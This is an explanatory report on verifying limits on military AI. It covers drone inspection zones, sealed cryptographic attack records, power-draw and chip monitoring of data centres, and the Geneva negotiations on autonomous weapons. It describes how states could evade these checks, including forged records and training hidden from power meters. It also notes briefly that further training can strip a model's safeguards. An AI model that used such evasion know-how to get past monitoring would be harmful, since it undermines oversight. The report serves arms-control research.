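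Inspectors could open part of the drone instead of trying to detect AI from outside. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts from the fact that a drone is a collection of subsystems. Mittelsteadt asks only whether AI could give the order to fire, whereas earlier experts had assumed that an inspector would need to read all of the drone's software, since a forbidden program could be hidden anywhere.

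The state would divide the drone's software into two kinds of zone. Quarantine zones stay closed, and the inspector assumes that each one contains AI. They would probably include the operating system and fuel management. Verification zones are open, and one of them must contain the subsystem that releases the missiles. The inspector reads that subsystem's code and traces every command it accepts to its source. The drone fails the inspection if a command to fire could come from a quarantine zone, and passes if it could come only from the human operator, through open zones without AI.

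To make inspection practical, a small program called a checkpoint would filter all messages to the missile subsystem. It could accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but block any order to fire from that AI. The code could be short enough for an inspector to understand. Leaving out the wire between the navigation and missile subsystems would block such orders even more reliably.

This arrangement is clever mainly because nobody has to understand a neural network. The state instead has to show that nothing in the closed zones can fire the weapon. But existing drones do not have these divisions, and Mittelsteadt expects states to introduce them gradually as they build new drones. The checkpoint may slow the drone down, and an enemy who has read the missile subsystem's code may find a way to attack it.

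The radio receiver leaves another gap, because the drone can check that an order came from its control station but not whether a person or a program there sent it. To rule out a program, the inspector would also have to examine the station and probably any network connected to it, and the inspection would start to resemble one of Maven.

Mittelsteadt also suggests a cruder check, in which an inspector looks for the specialised chips that run AI models quickly, without reading any code. If the missile subsystem neither contains nor connects to such a chip, AI probably does not control it. However, a small drone may not need a special chip, because ordinary processors can run simple models, and a large drone is likely to have AI chips for legal purposes such as navigation. Mittelsteadt therefore recommends this check only as a first look.

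### After the inspector leaves

All of these inspections show only the drone's state on the day of the visit. Gubrud and Altmann wrote in 2013 that turning a remotely operated weapon into a fully autonomous one "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Mittelsteadt proposes several ways to detect a later change, but each has a weakness.

The most mature method is a cryptographic hash, the same kind of digital fingerprint that could protect Maven's logs. Mittelsteadt put the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis through a common hash function, SHA-256, and got a string of 64 characters. An inspector could hash the approved software, then hash the drone's software on the next visit and compare the two results. A device on the drone could also broadcast a fresh hash at intervals.

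Older hash functions with official backing have turned out to have flaws. Mittelsteadt considered a break in the best current ones extremely unlikely but still advised having a plan for it. A more ordinary way to cheat is to have the device read a clean copy of the approved software while the drone runs something else. Legitimate updates also cause problems because each one changes the hash, so a force that updated its software every week would need an inspection every week.

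Another method relies on the faint radio waves that unshielded electronics give off as they run. A sensor would learn the drone's normal pattern and report anything unfamiliar. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a nearly identical technique detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. This is the closest method to the neutron test, but power lines, radar jamming and wear in the circuits can all change the signal. A larger problem is that idle code gives off no signal, so if the state never ran an attack program in peacetime, the sensor could not detect it until the day of the attack.

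Mittelsteadt also considers scrambling the code so that inspectors can keep a copy without understanding it. According to DARPA, the best methods at the time took about a day to crack.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a newer proposal to build the check into the hardware, using a tamper-resistant module attached to an AI chip. The module could certify what the chip is running, or block software that breaks an agreed rule. States could then show each other that their drones need a human in the loop. A module that enforces the rule would bind its owner in advance, whereas the owner of one that only certifies can stop cooperating at any time.

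Aarne and Petrie call the military use of their idea quite speculative. They do not know how to translate a rule about human control into something that a chip can check. They also ask how to stop a state from replacing the chip with an unrestricted one when war comes, and how a rival could confirm the installation without learning too much about the drone. Still, replacing the chips in a thousand drones takes workshops, spare parts and time, whereas new software only has to be uploaded. In Coe and Vaynman's model, that delay lowers a cheating state's chance of having the weapon before anyone reacts, so better detection can again make a difference.

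### Control before the drone exists

Arms control could also begin while developers are making the software. They use training data, a learning algorithm and computing power to produce a trained model, which is a file of numbers called weights. In *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, Li, Zhu and Lyu propose that regulators concentrate on the weights and the record of how developers trained them, because treaties written for physical weapons no longer suit military AI.

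None of these starting points separates the legal drone from the illegal one. Learning algorithms are mostly public. Pictures of tanks can train a model that draws a box around a tank on an operator's screen or one that guides a missile without an operator, and the two may be the same model. The training record would show that the model can recognise a tank, but not whether the drone's designers had connected it to the trigger.

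Testing may reveal more than training. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, argue that a powerful autonomous weapon needs long trials under its own control, which a state would struggle to hide on a large scale. The argument is weaker now that much autonomous flying is legal and routine, because from a distance a navigation test may look like a test of target selection. Developers can also do part of the work in simulators, where outsiders can't watch. Large trials with live missiles would remain hard to hide, so a rival might miss a handful of converted drones but notice a new kind of swarm.

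### Sealing a record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann concluded that nobody could prove in advance that a weapon had no autonomous option. They proposed checking instead whether a person had ordered each attack that took place. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons. Their proposed treaty would require an accountable person to select every target and order every attack by a remotely operated weapon. It would exempt defences against incoming missiles and shells, which leave people too little time to decide.

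The state would keep its own detailed records of each attack, and an international organisation would hold only hashes of them, with the times. The equipment includes two "glass boxes", one at the control station and one on the drone. Gubrud and Altmann chose the name because anyone could examine the boxes' hardware and software, unlike the contents of a black box. The table follows one invented attack on a missile launcher parked beside a road.

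| Time | Event | What the state stores | What the glass boxes store |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14:02:05** | The launcher appears on the operator's screen | The video and other data on the screen, and a film of the operator's hands on the controls | Nothing yet |
| **14:02:40** | The operator selects the launcher | The command, with codes identifying the operator and the commander | Nothing yet |
| **14:02:52** | The operator orders the launch | The order to fire | The box at the station stores a hash of the record and the time |
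| **14:02:54** | The missile leaves the drone | The drone's own data on the launch | The box on the drone detects the launch, and stores the time and a hash of the drone's data |
| **14:02:55** | The station sends its hash and time to the drone | Nothing new | The box on the drone stores a copy |

The treaty organisation would collect the hashes during its regular inspections or over a secure connection. They would be useless to a spy, because nobody can turn them back into video. Altmann expects the organisation to wait months, though probably not much longer than a year, before it asks for the full record of an attack, so that the contents no longer help the enemy. It could choose attacks at random or in response to a complaint.

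Suppose an inspector asks for the record of this attack the following spring. The inspector first calculates the hash of the record the state hands over and compares it with the hash from the station's glass box. If they match, nobody has altered the record since the attack. The order at 14:02:52 came before the launch at 14:02:54, as it should. The copy on the drone shows that the drone and station were in contact. The inspector can watch what the operator saw and judge whether 47 seconds with a clear picture of a launcher was enough. The identity codes show whom to question.

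A crude cheat would leave one of several traces. Witnesses might report a strike for which no hash exists. The station's timestamp might be later than the drone's, meaning the missile was launched before anyone ordered it. An edited record would no longer match its hash. The state might claim to have lost the record, but few would believe this after several such losses. Altmann adds clues from the battlefield, such as reactions too quick for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

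Random checks can be fairly effective even when they are few. If a state carries out n autonomous attacks and the organisation asks for a share p of all attack records, the chance that it asks for at least one of the forbidden attacks is about

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If there were 20 forbidden attacks, a request for 5% of the records has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a request for 10% has an 88% chance. Aarne and Petrie use the same formula for spot checks on newly made chips. But requesting the record of a forbidden attack exposes the cheating only if something in that record looks wrong.

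### Forged records

A hash proves only that a record has not changed since the glass box sealed it, so a determined cheat would forge the record before it was sealed, while the attack was happening. The drone would pick the target and send its picture to the station, where a program would issue the order under an operator's code and add old film of somebody's hands. The hashes would match, and the times would be in the right order.

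*A-Tag*, a 2026 paper on marking digital files, describes the same weakness in ordinary digital signatures: malware or a background program can produce a valid signature with nobody present. *A-Tag* would make the signing device check for a live person before it signs. That should help against an outsider who has stolen an operator's key, but it helps much less against a state that cheats, because the state can have a real person operate the device.

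The operator could press the button whenever a light came on. Every part of the record would then be genuine, including the operator's hands. Gubrud and Altmann try to exclude this by requiring the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment. The record would help an inspector because it shows how long the operator had and what was on the screen, which is more than a click on "approve" in a targeting program reveals. An operator who ordered 100 launches after two seconds each would be hard to defend. If the operator took 20 seconds, the argument would be about what counts as a human decision, which cryptography cannot resolve.

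### Secrecy of code

Governments are already trying to avoid having to share their software. In September 2026, the UN's expert group in Geneva was finishing its report on autonomous weapons. Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, said nothing in the text should be read as "requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to an automatic UN transcript. The chair agreed to record the statement.

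The statement is one government's interpretation and does not bind the others, but the Geneva talks work by consensus, so one government can block a treaty there. If states adopted Türkiye's interpretation, verification zones would become very difficult, because the inspector has to read the code that controls the missiles. Checks on training data would be ruled out. The Gubrud and Altmann scheme would still be possible, because it never requires anyone to disclose code.

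Türkiye also said that references to human control in the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. This reservation affects the scheme more directly, because a state could accept sealed records in principle and still refuse the rule that a person must order each attack, leaving no such rule for the records to verify. The Geneva definition causes a different problem. The chair explained that it depends on what a system is capable of doing, and inspectors cannot rule out hidden capabilities in a drone. Gubrud argued in 2014 that a ban on autonomous weapons "as such" may be impractical to verify, while a duty of human control in each attack can be checked.

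Records of attacks are sensitive because they would show how much detail a drone's camera captures and how its operators work, and much of that would still be true a year later. Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal only selected details to the inquiry. Altmann admits that nobody knows whether states will hand over the originals, and the Pentagon's silence on Minab is a reason to doubt that they will.

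### War conditions

The scheme would have to work during a war, while both sides are shooting down drones and jamming their radio links. If the link fails just after a legitimate launch, the station's hash never reaches the drone. Even an honest force would therefore have gaps in its records, so a dishonest one could blame its own gaps on the enemy. When a drone crashes in enemy territory, its glass box is lost too.

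Drones that destroy themselves on impact are a particular difficulty because Russia and Ukraine have used them in huge numbers. Altmann suggests that such a drone should send its data to the control station before impact, and that the station should calculate both hashes. There would then be no independent record on the drone, and all the evidence would come from the state's own equipment. In 2024, Altmann listed the rules for these weapons and a systematic study of cheating among the unfinished parts of the scheme.

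Inspectors would also have trouble reaching control stations near the front. Altmann instead proposes that each state gather the hashes on a national server, from which the organisation can download them. A state could leave some out before the download, so the organisation should collect them often. Once it has a hash, the state can no longer invent a different history for that attack.

The delay is the most serious weakness. Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defence secretary, who defined effective verification as detecting a significant violation early enough to deny the other side its benefit. If inspectors find a violation a year after the attack, the war may already be over. A state could also obey the rule for years, keep the autonomous software ready, and install it on the night of a surprise attack. The records would show no violation until then.

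Sealed records would deter violations much as war crimes investigations do, through fear of later exposure. That might be enough for a state that expects to keep fighting or trading while other states watch. Gubrud and Altmann say their measures are sufficient for autonomous weapons aimed at people and at non-strategic targets, but that states may need stronger measures for weapons that could decide a war.

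The scheme is cheap because, as Altmann notes, armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks and the additional software is in common use. Two states could try it as a confidence-building measure before agreeing to any ban, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. It would also help a force defend itself against a false accusation.

### Systems without a weapon

Mittelsteadt deliberately limits *AI Verification* to mechanical systems such as drones. Most of its methods require a machine with a trigger, because the inspector starts at the trigger and works backwards. A targeting program instead produces a recommendation on a screen. States could still put a verification zone around the part of the program that sends strike orders and check that only a person can activate that part. This would confirm that the software does not order strikes by itself, as the United States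 already says of Maven. It would not show how the software chose the targets it recommended.

Searching for AI chips would be useless in a military data centre, where the chips may have hundreds of permitted uses. A sensor for stray radio waves would have to handle all of those uses at once and software that changes every few days.

Sealed records transfer better, and a force could seal its targeting log for each strike in the same way. People on the ground see the explosions, so they could also point out a strike that had no record, but they could not spot missing entries in a log of the software's ordinary work. A glass box on the aircraft could still confirm the time of release. But the order might have come hours earlier and through several offices, so knowing that time would help little in working out who made the decision.

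Software that does not lead directly to a strike is even harder to inspect. A program might rank a thousand possible targets, of which officers attack 50, or it might tell a commander that an enemy is preparing to move. Aarne and Petrie concede that some dangerous military uses of AI may not be tied to any easily detected physical facility. An inspector could not ask for the record of a particular event involving such a program, because nobody outside the force would know the event had happened.

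## Monitoring computing power in data centres

Programs are easy to hide, but inspectors can count the tens of thousands of specialised chips that the largest AI models need. This is the strongest argument that limits on AI inside computer systems can be verified. Very few companies can make the chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three firms produce the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. States could therefore register AI chips at the factory and track them to the data centres.

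Lamberth and Scharre expected hardware controls to work mainly during model training. Other researchers have since worked out how monitoring might operate, in enough detail to estimate how much military AI it would miss.

### Six layers of evidence

The most detailed plan is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A government declares its large groups of AI chips and what it runs on them. Its rival or an international body must then verify that the declared work took place, that it obeyed the rules, that the known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centre is missing from the list. A government could cheat by exploiting a gap in any one of these checks.

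The plan has six "layers" of evidence, each of which could in principle settle all four points without the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in the chips** | Each chip signs a record of the programs, data and models it processes | Hackers have repeatedly broken such features | Needs research, and perhaps new chips |
| **Network taps** | Devices that both sides have examined copy a sample of the data passing between chips | The best version needs redesigned hardware around the chips | Needs research |
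| **Physical sensors** | Meters track power use, and inspectors re-run samples of the declared work | Small uses disappear in the margin of error | Needs research |
| **Whistleblowers** | Staff report violations in confidence to inspectors | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty | Usable soon |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well | Usable soon |
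| **Intelligence services** | States spy on each other, as they already do | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | In use |

Security features in the chips would reveal the most about how the chips are used, but they are hard to trust. Each chip has to keep a signing key secret from its owner, which may be a government with excellent engineers. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of this technology. Baker and colleagues think a robust version might require replacing millions of chips.

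Re-running declared work threatens secrecy, because the inspectors need the model and its data. Baker and colleagues propose a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and secure the machines inside, while the inspected state controls the building and everything that leaves it. Large files can go in, but only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", can come out. This would considerably ease the trade-off between transparency and security, provided that both sides trust the safeguards.

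The three layers that rely on people need little new technology. OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini, and a government would struggle to keep that many people quiet. But Baker and colleagues doubt that these layers would catch a small, carefully vetted team.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach similar conclusions about timing in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, and they assume that governments badly want an agreement. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Most of the other mechanisms need years of research, though physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

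One favoured idea is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips, while keeping connections fast within each group of, say, 128. A group can still answer questions, because text involves little data, but it cannot contribute efficiently to a large training run, in which thousands of chips have to exchange huge amounts of data.

### What power use reveals

Researchers began to test the sensor layer in 2026, with good results on a small scale. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, an advanced AI chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 language models or did other work, such as ordinary scientific computing. Using only the current, their software correctly identified whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing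 non-AI work 97% of the time. Training stands out because each step ends with an update to the model's weights, which briefly lowers power use.

The researchers then tried to disguise training as ordinary use, which slowed the training by 28–69%. The best disguise scattered small training updates among normal answers. The software caught this disguise only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, but at least 98% of the time after the researchers added a rule that looked for the dip.

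A later test, described in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), needed no examples of cheating. Kimpson recorded the same type of chip doing its declared work and set an alarm for anything that looked different. The alarm detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the test used one chip running a small model, and a dishonest operator could sabotage the method by secretly training during the reference recordings. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm's threshold, the alarm missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

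Measuring the amount of hidden computing is harder than recognising its type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much energy an older chip, the Nvidia A100, needs for each calculation. The answer varies with the number format and even with the numbers themselves, so a cheat can do the declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on something else. For declared work in a common 16-bit format, their figures give this limit on hidden work:

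H = the smaller of 2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

H is the most hidden computing that a power meter cannot rule out, and h is the amount of declared computing, both as shares of what the chip could do in the declared format. The first expression is the energy limit. A declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, and a hidden one can use as little as 0.51, so the uncertainty about each declared operation can hide up to 2.14 others. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds the 0.26. The second expression is the time limit, since hidden work has to fit into the time left over, although it can run twice as fast in a simpler format.

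The two limits meet when h is 0.42, where H is 1.16. A chip could do declared work for 42% of the time and hidden work for the rest, and the meter would show nothing suspicious. This is a worst case, but a constructed example of a disguised schedule still hid 0.41. If inspectors can re-run the declared work under the same conditions and the agreement imposes further restrictions, the limit falls to 0.059.

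If that best figure held for a data centre with 100,000 chips, the operator could still hide the use of 5,900 chips. At the speeds in the example below, training a very large model on that many chips would take about 16 months, so the check would slow a cheat down, but it would not hinder a task that needs only 20 chips. The same three researchers also looked for training in the power use of a whole data centre, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), but they used simulated data.

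### Finding undeclared data centres

Sensors help only in buildings inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how small a hidden site must be for outsiders to miss it. They measure size in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022.

Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 AI chips because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from the outside. The threshold of 10,000 comes from one analysis of public images. Intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller sites, but the threshold applies only when nobody is trying to hide the site.

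The chip registers also have gaps. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others but would still miss roughly a million. Tracking new chips as they leave the factory would not find these chips.

### Training a model and using one

How much military AI this monitoring would cover depends on how many chips a military task needs. The table compares training a very large model with two tasks that a targeting system might perform every day.

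| Task | Total operations | Assumed speed of one chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Train a very large model** | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁴ per second | 100,000 for about 29 days |
| **Scan a million images a day** | 10¹⁷ a day (10¹¹ per image) | 10¹⁴ per second | One, for about 17 minutes a day |
| **Answer 100,000 questions a day with a language model** | 2 × 10²⁰ a day (2 × 10¹⁵ per question) | 10¹⁴ per second | About two dozen, day and night |

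An operation is one multiplication or addition. The training total is the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report their models. The training speed assumes a chip newer than the A100, which can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit format. The speed for the other tasks is lower because chips that answer requests are idle much of the time. The figure for an image assumes a medium-sized object detection program. The figure for a question assumes a model with a trillion active weights that writes about a thousand word fragments. A hundred thousand questions a day would be one per Maven user.

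The assumptions could be badly wrong without changing the result. If each image took 100 times as much computation, the force would need two chips instead of one. The language model's chips would fill about a quarter of the 12-metre container and cost roughly $750,000 at 2025 prices. Training the model takes as many operations as answering those questions for nearly 1,400 years.

Training a specialised model can also take little computing power. Suppose a force trains its object detector on ten million pictures, goes through them 100 times, and uses three times as many operations per picture as scanning does. Training would then take 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or about nine days on one chip.

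Monitoring data centres can therefore limit who makes the largest models, but not what an armed force does with a finished one. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this about their own plan, which they designed for the use of thousands of chips over several months. Their list of possible rules includes limits on large models specialised for military purposes, but they note there that "small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow applications".

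Heavy use of language models is the main exception. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that AI systems increasingly become more capable by using more computing power when they run, for instance to reason at length or try many answers. If each of Maven's users had AI agents that sent a thousand requests a day, the system would need about 23,000 chips, which is enough for satellites to find. But the chips could sit among many thousands of others in a commercial cloud centre, as part of Maven already does, and a satellite image would not show what they were being used for.

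Monitoring training also becomes less effective over time. Ansari estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by roughly a factor of three per year. At that rate, in four years about 1,000 chips running for five weeks could match the training run in the table, and satellites would probably miss a site that small.

### Extending the checks to military use

Supporters of monitoring could reply that inspectors should visit military sites as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a monitored facility, with inspectors initially having continuous physical access. This threshold is much lower than Baker and colleagues' and would cover the two dozen chips in the example,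 though a force could evade it by splitting the chips between two trucks.

The treaty is meant to prevent AI far beyond human ability, not to restrict targeting software, but it would still have to cover military computers. If states exempted them, anyone who wanted to train a forbidden model would do it on a military base, where 10,000 chips could finish the training run in the table in about ten months. Scher and colleagues concede that verification risks leaking sensitive information. Even the location of a military data centre would help an enemy with missiles, although Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. States would be less willing to allow access to the machines, because they hold military intelligence as well as software.

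Inspectors could stay outside the machines and classify the work only from its power use. This would expose much less, but it would not show what a model is being used for. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe can show that a chip is running a language model instead of training one, but the chip does much the same arithmetic whether the model is summarising a supply report or an intercepted phone call. Scher and Thiergart's limit on connections has the same drawback, since it is designed to let people go on using finished models.

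Better sensors might eventually distinguish between such uses, but they would also be spying devices. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which other researchers worked out a model's design from a chip's physical emissions, and reconstructed users' text from the way certain models divide up their work internally. A military that learned of these results would have good reason to keep a rival's sensors away from its power cables.

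Researchers have also worked on more direct ways to check how computing power is used, mostly to protect customers or to confirm what an operator has declared. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a test that takes milliseconds and shows whether an answer came from the promised model or a substantially different one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to confirm that an operator has declared all of a cluster's work accurately, but leaves others to decide which work to allow. Neither method would show that an answer had been put in a target list.

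Ansari reviewed 20 ways to govern AI at the time of use, from logging requests to cutting off customers. Major companies already sell the technology for 15 of them. But Ansari rates 17 of the 20 as inadequate against a state that runs models on its own machines, and the other three as only partly effective. These are one researcher's judgements, although a second reviewer who checked seven of the separate ratings for technical readiness agreed on five. The main reason for the low ratings, which is hard to dispute, is that nearly all of the methods depend on a company that runs the model for its customer and is willing to enforce the rules. A force that runs its own copy does not need such a company.

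States could instead limit which models are built, so that it matters less how anyone uses them. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². This is the least intrusive option for armed forces, because most of the checking would happen where companies train models. The companies would bear more of the risk, since checks could expose their weights and training methods, which are valuable secrets. Everyone else would lose better models for medicine or research, because the same model can serve a hospital and an air force.

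Scher and Thiergart suggest a milder version, in which developers build models that refuse to help violate international agreements. They think a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the systems of their time. But Ansari cites evidence that further training can remove a model's safeguards, and an armed force that has the weights could do this on a few chips.

A cap on training would also miss much of the AI that armed forces want. The object detector in the example needs about a thirtieth of the computation at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. Developers have also already released the weights of some capable general models that exceed the proposed cap, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. A treaty could stop their successors, but it could not retrieve the copies people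 have already downloaded.

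## The Geneva text on lethal autonomous weapons

A ban on autonomous weapons would not depend on finding hidden chips, and governments have worked on it longer than on any other limit on military AI. They meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus.

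In 2023 the parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to draft elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from the group's last session, records how the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, concluded the work. He had revised a "rolling text" after each round of talks. It became a draft report on 7 July 2026 (CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1), which he revised on 3 September (Rev.1). The group adopted the final report on the night of 4 to 5 September, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

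Quotations here are from the 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The debates of September 2026 show where the final report departs from it.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Under the December text, a LAWS consists of at least one weapon and some technological components in a "functionally integrated combination". The system can "identify, select, and engage a target", and it can carry out all three tasks "without intervention" by an operator. The experts call this definition a "characterisation" because they may still change it.

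"Functionally integrated combination" means the parts must work together but need not be in one casing. A missile battery controlled by a program in a distant data centre, with no person in between, would count. The characterisation can therefore cover a military's internal network, but only where the network controls a weapon directly. A later draft, which Sari (2026) quotes, applied "functionally integrated" to the technological components alone. The United States proposed another wording, and South Korea's delegate treated the changes as mostly technical.

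The word "can" makes the definition wide. On the last evening the chair put on record, according to the United Nations transcript, that a system meets the definition because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function and had not adopted them. The ban on blinding lasers, by contrast, depends on what a laser is for. A test of capability closes one loophole, because a government can easily deny a purpose.

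In September 2025 the chair's text still read "select and engage", without "identify". Whether to add the word was part of one of the session's most debated issues, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The word is difficult because it can mean two things. Identifying a target can mean making a target profile (a description of what to attack, such as the outline and heat pattern of a missile launcher) or matching an object in front of the camera to an existing profile.

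The choice matters because a LAWS has to perform all three tasks without a person. Suppose engineers load the launcher profile into a drone, which then flies over enemy territory and attacks whatever matches. The drone is a LAWS if identifying means matching objects to the profile, but not if it means making the profile, because the engineers did that. Autonomous weapons generally work from profiles that people have supplied, so the second meaning would cover little except weapons that select what kind of thing to attack without human input. States would give up almost nothing by banning those.

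The December text includes "identify", but adds that a system still counts as a LAWS when "a human operator sets the parameters of the target(s)", so the drone with the loaded profile qualifies. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes the January meeting where the chair presented the new version to observers. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, had asked states to keep the definition broad so that later rules could address all the problems of growing autonomy.

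During 2026 the group added an exception for a "specific group of targets" that people have already chosen. Germany's delegate linked it to "fire-and-forget" weapons, which steer themselves after launch. In the United Nations transcript, several delegations object to the exception. Ireland's delegate said that the longer a weapon operates, the less the crew can rely on its original assessment. A crew might identify a military convoy at noon, for example, and by three o'clock a bus full of refugees might have joined it. Brazil wanted the exception to depend on the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", so that people would have to choose each target and not only the group.

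The chair kept "specific group of targets" and explained on the last evening how to read it. It means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A class of targets from which the weapon makes its own choice does not qualify. He also said that capability governs the whole definition, including the manner of engagement. A drone that can choose within a class should therefore count even on a day when its crew sends it against one formation, which makes the loophole smaller than Ireland feared. His reading leads to these results:

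| System | LAWS? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone whose operator selects every target and orders every launch** | No | A person intervenes |
| **The same drone with an autonomous mode that its owner never uses** | Yes | It is capable of attacking alone |
| **Drone that searches an area for any missile launcher** | Yes | People chose the class, and the drone chooses the target |
| **Missile that can only home in on a convoy its crew has found** | No | People chose the group |
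| **Software that recommends targets to an officer** | No | The officer selects the target |

The phrase "without intervention" sets no minimum for what a person has to do. A state could therefore escape the rules by adding a button that an operator must press before the weapon fires, however little the operator knows about the target.

The word "lethal" comes from the title of the group's mandate and excludes very few systems. Panama's delegate argued that the term has no basis in humanitarian law, which protects civilians from death and injury and their property from damage. South Korea wanted to write lethal force into the definition. The compromise kept "lethal" in the name and added that a system still counts even if its attack only injures people or destroys objects.

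### Weapons to ban and weapons to control

The December text treats LAWS in two tiers. States may never use LAWS that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. States may not use any LAWS to attack civilians, or in circumstances where they cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects as the law requires. They must also not make, stockpile or transfer LAWS that cannot comply with the law, apart from a few for training and for developing countermeasures.

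Most of this is already illegal with any weapon, so the ban mainly restates existing law. Each state also decides, in its own legal review, whether the ban applies to its weapons. A government that thinks its drone can tell a launcher from a lorry will conclude that the ban does not cover it.

States may use the remaining LAWS under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal position, and either be able to switch them off in time or fit them with a way to disable themselves. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and prevent the weapons from significantly changing their own mission, for instance by learning in flight.

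The limits on time and area are the most practical part. An officer who sends the launcher-hunting drone over 50 square kilometres for two hours can check a recent map of that area for schools and hospitals. Nobody can do that for a whole province over a month. But the text sets no numerical limits, and most of these measures are ones states "should" take, so one army could allow two hours and another two months without either breaking a rule.

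The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants rules that go further than existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC argues that such weapons would endanger wounded or surrendering soldiers as well as civilians, and that police forces and armed groups might acquire them.

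It would also restrict LAWS to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects, such as a civilian bus that carries troops for a day, become military only through their use. The bus may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. Similarly, the school site at Minab had stopped being part of a military compound years before the attack.

Both rules would be clearer than a general duty to obey humanitarian law. Investigators can usually establish whether a missile hit a tank, a bus or a group of people, but they would still have to show that a machine had chosen the target.

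### What the final report lost

The final report kept the definition, a requirement of human judgement, measures to reduce risk and provisions on accountability. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, contains delegates' complaints about what had gone. Campaigners at Human Rights Watch published their own list. Together with the chair's account of the draft of 3 September, in another United Nations transcript, they show these changes:

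| In the December 2025 text | By the final report |
|---|---|
| **No manufacture, stockpiling or transfer** of LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law | The chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |
| **Design and development** covered, as well as use | References gone, according to Human Rights Watch |
| **No use if a state cannot anticipate and limit the effects** | Brazil said the report no longer properly recognised this rule |
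| **Compliance with international law** in general | Only the law that applies in armed conflict |
| **Due regard for ethical considerations** | Gone |
| **Use only against military objects** | Gone by the July draft, according to the ICRC |
| **Legal review of modified weapons** | France listed it as missing, and the United States said the group needed more time on it |
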